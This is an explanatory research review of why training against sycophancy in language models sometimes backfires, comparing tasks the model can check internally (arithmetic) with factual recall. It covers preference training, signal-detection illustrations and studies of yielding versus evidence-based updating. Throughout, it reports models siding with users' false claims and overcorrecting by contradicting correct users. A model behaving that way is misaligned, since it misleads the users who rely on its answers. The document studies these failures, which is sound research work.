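# When training-time mitigations backfire in language models, and whether it matters that the model can check the answer

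## Mitigations, backfire and two kinds of checking

Large language models often come out of training with unwanted habits, such as inventing facts or siding with a user's stated view when that view is wrong (sycophancy). A training-time mitigation is a change to a model's training meant to remove such habits, unlike an instruction or filter that developers add when people use the model. Some mitigations backfire, which means they reduce a habit on one kind of task and make it worse on another. One proposal is that where this happens depends on whether the model can check the answer.

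If a user writes that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 126 is 21, the message contains everything the model needs to check the claim. Dividing 126 by 84 leaves a remainder of 42, and 42 divides 84 exactly, so the correct answer is 42. But if a user writes that a little-known cellist is a painter by profession, the model can't find the mistake by calculation. It must either have learned the cellist's profession from its training text or look it up.

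Skill at the first kind of task brings little skill at the second. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters scored 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 30.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The previous generation of the model had scored 49.2% and 37.2%. The two tests differ in difficulty, so their scores can't be compared directly with each other, but between generations the maths score nearly doubled while the recall score fell.

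### How developers train behaviour

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good replies, written by people or by existing models, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. A mitigation at this stage might be a few thousand conversations in which the assistant politely corrects a mistaken user.

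Preference training works from comparisons. A rater, human or machine, sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives every reply a score *r*. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

P(reply *y* beats reply *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))

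Here *x* is the prompt and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The language model then trains to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each reply has an implicit reward, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. Training increases this reward for the better reply relative to the worse one.

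Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own replies, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the score comes from a fixed rule-based checker instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. The paper's recipe uses maths problems with known answers and instructions where a program can test whether the reply complies.

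### How preference training can strengthen sycophancy

Human raters prefer replies that agree with the user, at least slightly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model that Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant scored a sycophantic reply above a truthful and well-explained one 45% of the time. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 drafts, which made it hard to beat.

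Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what such a taste does once training optimises for it. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*) and rescales, where β now stands for the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a share *p* of the starting model's replies to some prompt agree with the user's false claim. Training then changes that share by

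*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(β*r*) among agreeing and correcting replies, and *Z* is the rescaling factor. Agreement grows exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) matters as well: it is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the claim, so training hardly moves a model that is already sure of its answer. When Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and correcting replies with public reward models, agreement had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from ever more drafts raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

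A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

How much preference training contributes to sycophancy is much less settled than these accounts suggest. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open model families at every training stage on three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference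 Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which dropped correct answers under pushback 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. On Yang and colleagues' pushback test, which used longer and more argumentative rebuttals, the model's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% after DPO.

Blank and colleagues have the better causal evidence, because they intervened on the data. The preferred replies in much of the DPO set came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small, far less sycophantic model. When they swapped the labels on those pairs, the rate after training was 0.6%. Almost none of the data showed a user disputing a fact, and none showed an assistant giving in. On another model family, Tülu 3, both teams found that the original DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy under pushback. So preference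 training can make a model much more sycophantic, even when the data look harmless, and whether it does depends on which model's replies are labelled as preferred.

The dispute may also be partly about two different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, while giving up a stated answer after an objection that gave no argument appeared mainly after post-training. Yang and colleagues' base models do not fit this pattern neatly, because they often gave up their answers, although the rebuttals they faced did include arguments. Whichever stage causes the sycophancy, developers usually try to fix it with more training.

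### What counts as backfire

A mitigation backfires when it makes the target behaviour, or a closely related one, worse on some class of tasks than it is in a suitable control. The comparison with a control is important, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model sides with mistaken users on 40% of sums and 40% of trivia questions. After its developer trains it against sycophancy, the rate falls to 5% on sums but rises to 55% on trivia. The developer also gives a copy of the original model the same amount of training on unrelated text, and the copy sides with mistaken users on 42% of the trivia. Only the 13 points between 42 and 55 count as backfire, because the unrelated training also raised the rate by 2 points.

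If the trivia rate had stayed at 40%, the mitigation would have had no effect on trivia. If the copy had also reached 55%, the likely explanation would be general damage, which any further training can cause whatever its content, and which needs its own tests. In an accepted trade-off, both rates might fall to 5% while the model declines more questions, and the developer knows this and considers it acceptable.

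The line between backfire and a trade-off is blurry. A model that stops siding with mistaken users may start contradicting users who are right. This overcorrection is close enough to the original fault to count as backfire here, though a developer who had measured a small rise in it and accepted that rise could reasonably call it a trade-off.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) report an early possible case of backfire in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true, then tested them on absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The larger models became almost perfect at rejecting the sums, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, switched to always agreeing with the sums, although the same training had made it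 less likely to echo users' opinions on subjects like politics. The study only compared the models before and after this training, so it cannot rule out that other fine-tuning would have harmed so small a model's answers just as much.

### What a model can check

A task is internally checkable if the model can test the answer using only the prompt and its own computation. A task is externally checkable if the answer depends on facts not in the prompt. This division is useful but coarse, so it helps to split each category in two.

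The clearest case of internal checking is an answer that the model can recompute from the prompt, such as a greatest common divisor. Whether it can do this depends on the model. With no user opinion in the prompt, the larger Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all of the absurd sums, while the smallest only beat random guessing, so it could barely check them. A model that can check an answer may still reply incorrectly. Before the mitigation, even the larger models tended to endorse the sums once a user had done so.

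A text in the prompt can also support or contradict a claim. If the conversation includes a biography of the cellist, the model can compare the user's statement with it, but cannot test whether the biography is right. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022), which introduced PopQA, found that adding a retrieved Wikipedia passage let a small model beat a version of GPT-3 on the 4,000 most obscure questions. But on questions about well-known subjects, misleading passages sometimes made large models do worse than they would have with no passage.

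The external side divides into facts the model knows and facts it does not. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two by asking a model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact is highly known if the most probable answer is always right, maybe known if it is sometimes right, weakly known if only random samples are ever right, and unknown if no answer is right. For example, when the model was asked for Scott McGrew's occupation, its most probable answers included film director and actor. The correct answer, journalist, appeared only among the random samples, so the fact was weakly known.

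These grades change with how the model answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer recovered 40 to 65% of facts that they had stored but could not produce directly, compared with 5 to 15% of facts that they had not stored. Recalling a fact is also a weaker check than doing a calculation. A model can test a proposed divisor by dividing, but it can check a person's occupation only against what it recalls, and it sometimes accepts the user's claim even when its recollection is strong. Yao and colleagues measured how much a model favored its answer over the alternative before anyone objected. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up strongly favored answers about as often as weakly favored ones.

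### What the trainer can check

The trainer also needs to check answers in order to assign rewards, and it can sometimes check answers that the model can't. For trivia with an answer key, a short program can compare the reply with the key, but the model may be unable to check its own answer. Every question in the set that Gekhman and colleagues used had a recorded answer, yet 36% of the facts were unknown to the model they studied. "Verifiable" in "verifiable rewards" refers only to what the trainer can check.

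Conversely, a model might be able to verify a long derivation that a hurried rater cannot follow. The human raters in Sharma and colleagues' study had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, and they picked the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Whether the model can check an answer affects what a reward can teach it. Rewarding the right answer to a greatest common divisor problem encourages the model to do the calculation. If the question is about a fact the model doesn't know, calculation won't help, so it can only guess or rely on a cue in the prompt, such as what the user believes. Even on arithmetic, a reliable answer key doesn't fully prevent the model from learning to rely on such cues. In the fine-tuning data of *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the user's proposed divisor is always correct, so agreeing with the user always gives the right answer.

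Separate papers offer three explanations of why mitigations backfire. The first is that a model can correct only what it can check, so training it to stand up to users helps with arithmetic but backfires on facts it doesn't know. The second is that good and bad changes of mind depend on the same mechanisms, so training a model to resist pressure also makes it resist evidence. The third is that training teaches the easiest way to satisfy the objective, which may be a shortcut, such as disagreeing with every user, that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere.

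## The view that a model can only correct what it can check

Training can link a new response to a difference that already exists inside the model. Suppose a model's internal state differs depending on whether a user proposes a right or a wrong divisor. Training against sycophancy rewards the model for agreeing with right divisors and objecting to wrong ones, so it can link objecting to that internal difference, and the link should carry over to arithmetic problems the model has never seen. But if the model never learned that a particular person is a cellist, its internal state is much the same whether the user names the right profession or the wrong one, so training has no difference to link objections to. Training can still raise the model's score by making it object more often to everyone, including users who are right.

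Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a related premise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that invented facts begin as classification failures, because the statistical pressures of pretraining will lead a model to produce some incorrect statements when it cannot tell them from facts.

### An illustration from signal detection

Signal detection theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a user's mistake. Let the evidence that a claim is wrong be a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 when the user is right and *d* when the user is wrong, so *d* measures how well the model can tell the two apart. The model objects when the evidence exceeds a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of users are right, the total error rate is

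*p* × [1 − Φ(*t*)] + (1 − *p*) × Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The first term counts correct users whom the model contradicts, and the second counts mistaken users whom it does not. The numbers below are invented, and they illustrate the argument without being evidence for it. Users are right 80% of the time, and training lowers the threshold from 3 to 1.5.

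| | Correct users contradicted | Mistaken users not contradicted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 3, before training | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.500 = 10.1% |
| *d* = 3, after training | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.067 = 6.7% |
| *d* = 0.5, before training | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.994 = 20.0% |
| *d* = 0.5, after training | 6.7% | 84.1% | 0.8 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.841 = 22.2% |

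The same training helps on tasks where the model can check the answer and does harm where it barely can. A developer who measured only how often the model sides with mistaken users would see an improvement in both cases. Lowering the threshold never makes a model side with mistaken users more often, so this argument can explain overcorrection but not a rise in sycophancy. Sycophancy would rise only if training reduced *d* or raised the threshold on some tasks.

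The result also depends on how often users are right. With *d* = 0.5, the lower threshold increases total error only if more than about 70% of users are right. If half are right, total error falls from 49.8% to 45.4%. With *d* = 3, the break-even point is about 87%, and if 95% of users are right, total error rises from 2.6% to 6.7%. So the lower threshold may increase error even on a task that the model can check well, if users seldom make mistakes.

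The threshold with the lowest total error is

*t*\* = *d*/2 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*d*

For users who are right 80% of the time, the best threshold is 1.96 when *d* = 3 and 3.02 when *d* = 0.5. When the evidence is weak, the original threshold of 3 was therefore almost ideal, and the best policy was to object very rarely. Training data can move the model far from that policy. If half the users in the data are mistaken, the best threshold for the data is *d*/2. If the model applies that threshold to users who are right 80% of the time, its error rate is 6.7% when *d* = 3 and 40.1% when *d* = 0.5.

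All this assumes that the two tasks share one threshold and that training moves this threshold without changing *d*. A model with separate thresholds for sums and trivia could become stricter about sums without becoming stricter about trivia.

Researchers can estimate both quantities from behaviour if they test users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models. In these, *d* is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong claims the model objects to, *F* is the share of right claims it objects to, and *z* is the inverse of Φ. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory on models' judgements about texts. Prompts meant to bias the answers moved the threshold reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, and changed the model's ability to discriminate in only three. That is roughly what the theory requires,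 though the study changed prompts, not training. When the prompt stated a base rate, five of six post-trained models overreacted, shifting by 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark amount, so telling a model how often users are right may not produce the right threshold.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the *d* = 3 rows. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was given 500 maths word problems, once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. Under ordinary self-correction prompts, it accepted about 8 to 11% of the wrong hints and all of the valid ones. Under a stricter procedure, which examines the reasoning as well as the answer, it accepted none of the wrong hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones. Accuracy rose from around 85% to 90.5%.

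### Self-correction without outside feedback

Most of the evidence for this view comes from prompting finished models, not from training them. It can show which mistakes a model can find, but not how that ability would affect the results of training.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported discouraging early results. The researchers asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The models could not reliably judge whether they were right, and GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. School word problems contain everything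 needed to check the answer, so a particular model may be unable to check its answers even on a task that is checkable in principle.

Newer models correct themselves much better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substituting them into each clause. All five models became more accurate after reviewing their own answers, and the reviews removed about two thirds of the initial errors on average. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. The gains were smaller and less regular on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They were larger on subtasks that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although two other language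 models rated how verifiable each subtask was. Gains were also larger on subtasks that demanded more reasoning (a correlation of 0.54).

The contrast is clearest among answers that were right before review. Review spoiled at most 2.1% of all answers on SAT, up to 13.25% on BBEH, and between 6% and 9.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Few of the exam answers were right to begin with, so the spoiled answers were a large share of the right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the exam questions correctly, and review spoiled 8.5 of those 11 percentage points, more than three quarters of its right answers. Three other models lost between half and two thirds of theirs, and Gemini Pro lost about a quarter. On SAT, no model lost more than 6% of its right answers.

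Haiku's exam score still rose slightly, to 13.5%, because most of its answers had been wrong and a new one had some chance of being right. Haiku seems to have changed its answers largely regardless of whether they were correct. The comparison is imperfect because Stav and colleagues included a separate criticism step for the exam and for BBEH but not for SAT.

Model size also matters. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found that asking models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to criticise their own reasoning made the reasoning slightly worse, by 0.14 standard deviations on average. Giving them correct reference material improved it by 0.41 standard deviations. Other language models scored the reasoning, so both figures depend on their judgments.

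### Producing an answer and recognising one

If this view is right, a model should gain more from judging its own answers in maths than on factual questions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mind the Gap*. They had base models write 128 answers to each question and judge each one, then kept those the model rated well. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them. In maths, this gap was always positive for medium-sized and large models when they reasoned before judging. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point at every size, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that judging doesn't help here because stating a fact and recognising it both depend on having learned it.

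Checking a completed sudoku grid is easy in theory, yet in their experiments only the largest models improved. Filtering added 17 points to the 8.8% accuracy of the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters, but added nothing for the one with 7 billion. The smaller models apparently could not check the grids.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) dispute the claim about facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to state the invented ones far more than their ability to recognise them. Frontier models showed a similar gap on real facts. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of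 correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

In the terms of the illustration, that is a *d* of about 2.0. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.5 would then reduce total error from 16.9% to 11.5%, and the same change helps for any *d* between roughly 0.9 and 3.6. A model may therefore be able to learn to correct users on a fact it often fails to recall. But the models never became reliable at both stating and recognising winning lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. And when Davidson and colleagues trained a model on a changed fact, it stated the new answer but still accepted the old one, so it would have let a user's outdated claim pass.

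The two studies' results are probably compatible. Song and colleagues' filter had to reject the model's own mistakes, which are wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability. The wrong answers in Davidson and colleagues' study came from outside the model, as a user's false claims do. Their more optimistic result is therefore the closer match to sycophancy, except where users share a misconception that the model also learned.

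There is also some direct evidence that models yield more when they are less likely to know the answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a suggested wrong answer. They tested a suggestion from the user and one attributed to a Stanford professor, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, models adopted the suggestion more often on questions they had got wrong without it. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's suggestion on 25% of the questions it had got wrong and 8% of those it had got right. But the questions a model gets wrong may also differ in other ways from those it gets right, so the study cannot show that ignorance caused the yielding.

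Reasoning gave the models a chance to check, and it usually helped. When Qwen 2.5 was originally right, reasoning cut its rate of yielding to the user from 38% to 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose instead, from 8% to 17%.

### What fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches

Studies that fine-tune models on facts they do not know are more relevant to the question because they change the training, though none trains against sycophancy. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in a set of questions and answers. Their model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if they stopped training early, but if they continued until the model had learned the whole set, it began to fail on things it had known before. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and its accuracy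 on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A linear model summarised the runs well. It predicted accuracy, in percentage points, as

36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. The damage also reached kinds of question that were missing from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on what it knew.

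Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how such a habit could arise. When a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best it can do is a single "blind guess", the distribution of answers *P*(*y*) that minimises the total loss

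Σ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ)

over the unfamiliar examples, where *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*. The question itself does not appear in *P*(*y*), so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, making B the answer to half of the unfamiliar ones and C the answer to the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved closer to an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. A reinforcement learning experiment gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, and declined when doing so scored 0. Reward models showed the same pattern and could learn to rate every unfamiliar answer as correct.

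The blind guess is close to the threshold argument, since in both cases a model that cannot tell examples apart learns one response to all of them. By the same reasoning, if a developer's anti-sycophancy data showed an assistant correcting users about facts the model had never learned, the model could learn to correct users confidently whenever it was unsure. This is one reason to filter such data by what the model knows. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports one of the few related training results, which is that models trained simply to distrust users could reject a correct answer that a user tentatively suggested.

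Guessing may not be the main reason that models lose facts they used to know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against another, interference between similar facts. The researchers taught a small model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to guess, both sets should have done about the same damage, because both were equally unknown to it. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 new facts, names that were only partly realistic did less damage than the realistic names but more than the codes.

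Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a memory in which each subject has a direction, or key. When the model learns a new fact, the score of a possible answer for an old subject changes in proportion to the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan a little towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.

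The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different questions. Kang and colleagues studied how a model answers when it never learned the fact, and Kaplan and colleagues studied facts that a model had learned and then lost. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with place names did not test for damage to answers on a different kind of question, so Gekhman and colleagues' result on founders may still need another explanation. The threshold argument leaves out interference, which reduces *d* by destroying the evidence the model would use to detect a mistake. The model could then agree with mistaken users more often than before.

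### Models that do not check what they could

The main objection to this view is that models often fail to use a check available to them. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models gave way to a user's pushback on questions where they showed no uncertainty. On a set of medical diagnosis questions, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters gave way on 48.9% of these, compared with 52.3% of all the questions. If models gave way mainly because they didn't know the answer, the difference should have been larger.

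Models also overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in somebody else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives its average rate as 64.5% across 14 open models. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led some models to correct it, so they had the ability but had not used it. Models also often notice a problem without fixing it. When eleven models worked on rebus puzzles in *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), between 33% and 67% of the reasoning traces in which they identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

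*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) shows how easily a model can skip a check. Madiraju added a premise to maths word problems that nothing in the problem supported. Some premises were usable, such as the price at which a character sells each item, and others were inert, such as the character's birthplace. The question then required a total in dollars, which the original problem did not determine. Given the birthplace, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information, but given the price, it multiplied 14 items by 3 dollars and answered 42.

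Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, making the premise usable reduced the share of replies that flagged the question as unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. For the smallest model, the share fell from 85% to 55% when the premise concerned someone named in the problem. Madiraju notes that nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question, and that accepting what a user stipulates is a normal way to read a word problem. The experiment therefore shows that checking depends on whether the model has something to calculate with, but not that models fail a check when asked to do one.

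The smallest model's failure in a smaller test is harder to excuse. Madiraju changed a number in the middle of a worked solution so that it contradicted the problem, and the model flagged the error only 34% of the time. When the change came late in the solution, the model recovered the right answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing.

Madiraju also told the same small model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding, but this check did not help either. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 0.300 to 0.050. Greater suspicion alone would not explain both drops, unless the model was asking about contradictory questions it should have rejected. This was one prompt on one model, so it is only weak evidence about verification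 prompts in general, and no evidence about training.

A defender of the view can reply that training could bring out the unused ability, since a mitigation has something to work with if the internal difference exists and the model ignores it. That seems right, but it changes what the view predicts. The outcome would then depend on how much of the available evidence the model uses when a user is pressing it, and a greatest common divisor problem could behave like obscure trivia. The view would still be testable if researchers measured *d* on each task before training and used it to predict where the mitigation would do harm. If they inferred *d* from the harm afterwards, any result would fit the view.

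## The view that good and bad changes of mind share the same machinery

Giving up a right answer under pressure and correcting a wrong answer after reading good evidence involve many of the same steps. In both cases the model has to detect that a new message conflicts with its earlier answer, count the message against that answer, and produce a different one. If the same parts of the network carry out these steps both times, training that weakens a model's reaction to contradiction will also weaken its response to evidence. On this view, training makes the model change its answer too rarely, whereas in the signal-detection illustration it made the model object too readily. The harm could appear on any task, including those where the model can check the answer.

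There is some reason to expect good and bad changes of mind to share some of the same machinery. Pretraining teaches a model to use any earlier text that helps with prediction, and the model receives both a user's mistaken claim and an encyclopaedia passage as earlier text. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, which fits this account.

### Measuring both kinds of change

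*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea most directly. It defines unsupported yielding as dropping a right answer when pressed without evidence, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. In one example, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then switches to poet when the user expresses doubt. In another, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself after reading a note about Max Bruch's concerto.

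Each test has two turns. The model answers a question and then receives a follow-up message. A pressure message suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. An evidence message gives a reference note that supports the right answer. A variant presents the same note as the user's own opinion. The two rates are

yielding rate = (right answers that turn wrong after pressure) / (all answers that were right at first)

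updating rate = (wrong answers that turn right after evidence) / (all answers that were wrong at first)

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate.

The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; PopQA, which asks about little-known facts; EX-FEVER, which contains claims to mark true or false; and AQuA, which contains algebra word problems. The notes were Wikipedia passages for TruthfulQA and PopQA, written explanations for EX-FEVER, and worked solutions for AQuA.

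Before any further training, three of the four models gave up 50% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, averaged across the datasets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, gave up 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note. That rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same note was presented as the user's opinion, so the source of a claim already had some effect on the models' answers.

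### What the training changed

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on preference pairs built from each model's own earlier answers. In the anti-pressure pairs, the preferred reply keeps a right answer when the user pushes back. In the updating pairs, the preferred reply changes to the right answer after evidence is presented. They trained each model on each kind of pair separately and on both together. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentage-point changes from the original model.

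| Dataset | Training data | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Updating | +20.7 | +7.8 | +7.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Updating | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
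| EX-FEVER | Updating | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Updating | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The most striking result is on EX-FEVER, where anti-pressure training cut yielding by 32.9 points but also cut updating by 53.7 points with reference notes and 48.9 points with the user's opinion. The original model had updated 79.9% and 56.4% of the time, respectively, on a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, so most of its updating disappeared. Conversely, training on updating data made the model yield more on three of the four datasets.

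These comparisons use the original model as the baseline, rather than a model given the same amount of unrelated training. General damage from training is still an unlikely cause of the EX-FEVER loss, because training the same model by the same method on updating data changed its updating there by only −12.5 and +9.1 points. The task's format may explain more of the loss. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that starts out wrong becomes right by switching. A model that had become reluctant to switch for any reason would update less on EX-FEVER, even if it read evidence as well as before.

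Across all four models, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. The trade-off is less uniform than that count suggests, because some of the losses are very small. Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point loss on TruthfulQA, for example, amounts to about two answers. The training method also affects the size of the loss. With supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, yielding fell in 13 combinations and updating worsened in 9 of them, but Llama-3.1-8B's updating on EX-FEVER fell by only about 10 points, and its yielding fell by about the same amount.

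### The results by dataset

Ma and colleagues treat the trade-off as general and do not sort their datasets by whether a model can check the answer, so the following interpretation is not theirs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern of harm is nearly the opposite of what the checking view predicts. After anti-pressure training, the model improved on both measures on PopQA, where it often cannot check a fact. Its updating score fell by 18.3 to 53.2 points on AQuA, where it could check an answer by doing the algebra.

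The smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed a milder version of this pattern. With reference notes, its updating fell by 18.1 points on EX-FEVER and 18.7 on AQuA, but rose by 5.0 on PopQA. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse. With reference notes, its updating fell by 3.4 points on PopQA and rose by 1.9 on AQuA. With the user's opinion, its updating on PopQA fell by 15.7 points.

After anti-pressure training, Qwen3-8B yielded more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, even though it had more anti-pressure examples than any other model. It had rarely yielded before training, so there was little to improve. On TruthfulQA and PopQA it also updated more, as we would expect if yielding and updating shared the same machinery, but on EX-FEVER it updated less.

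These results don't isolate the effect of checkability, because every updating test put the evidence in the prompt. A model had to read a passage to correct an answer on PopQA, not recall the fact, and it could correct one on AQuA by following a worked solution without doing the algebra itself. The datasets also differ in format, since PopQA has open questions and AQuA has five answer choices per question. The Llama results do count against a simple version of the checking view, which holds that a task is safe from harm if the model can compute the answer.

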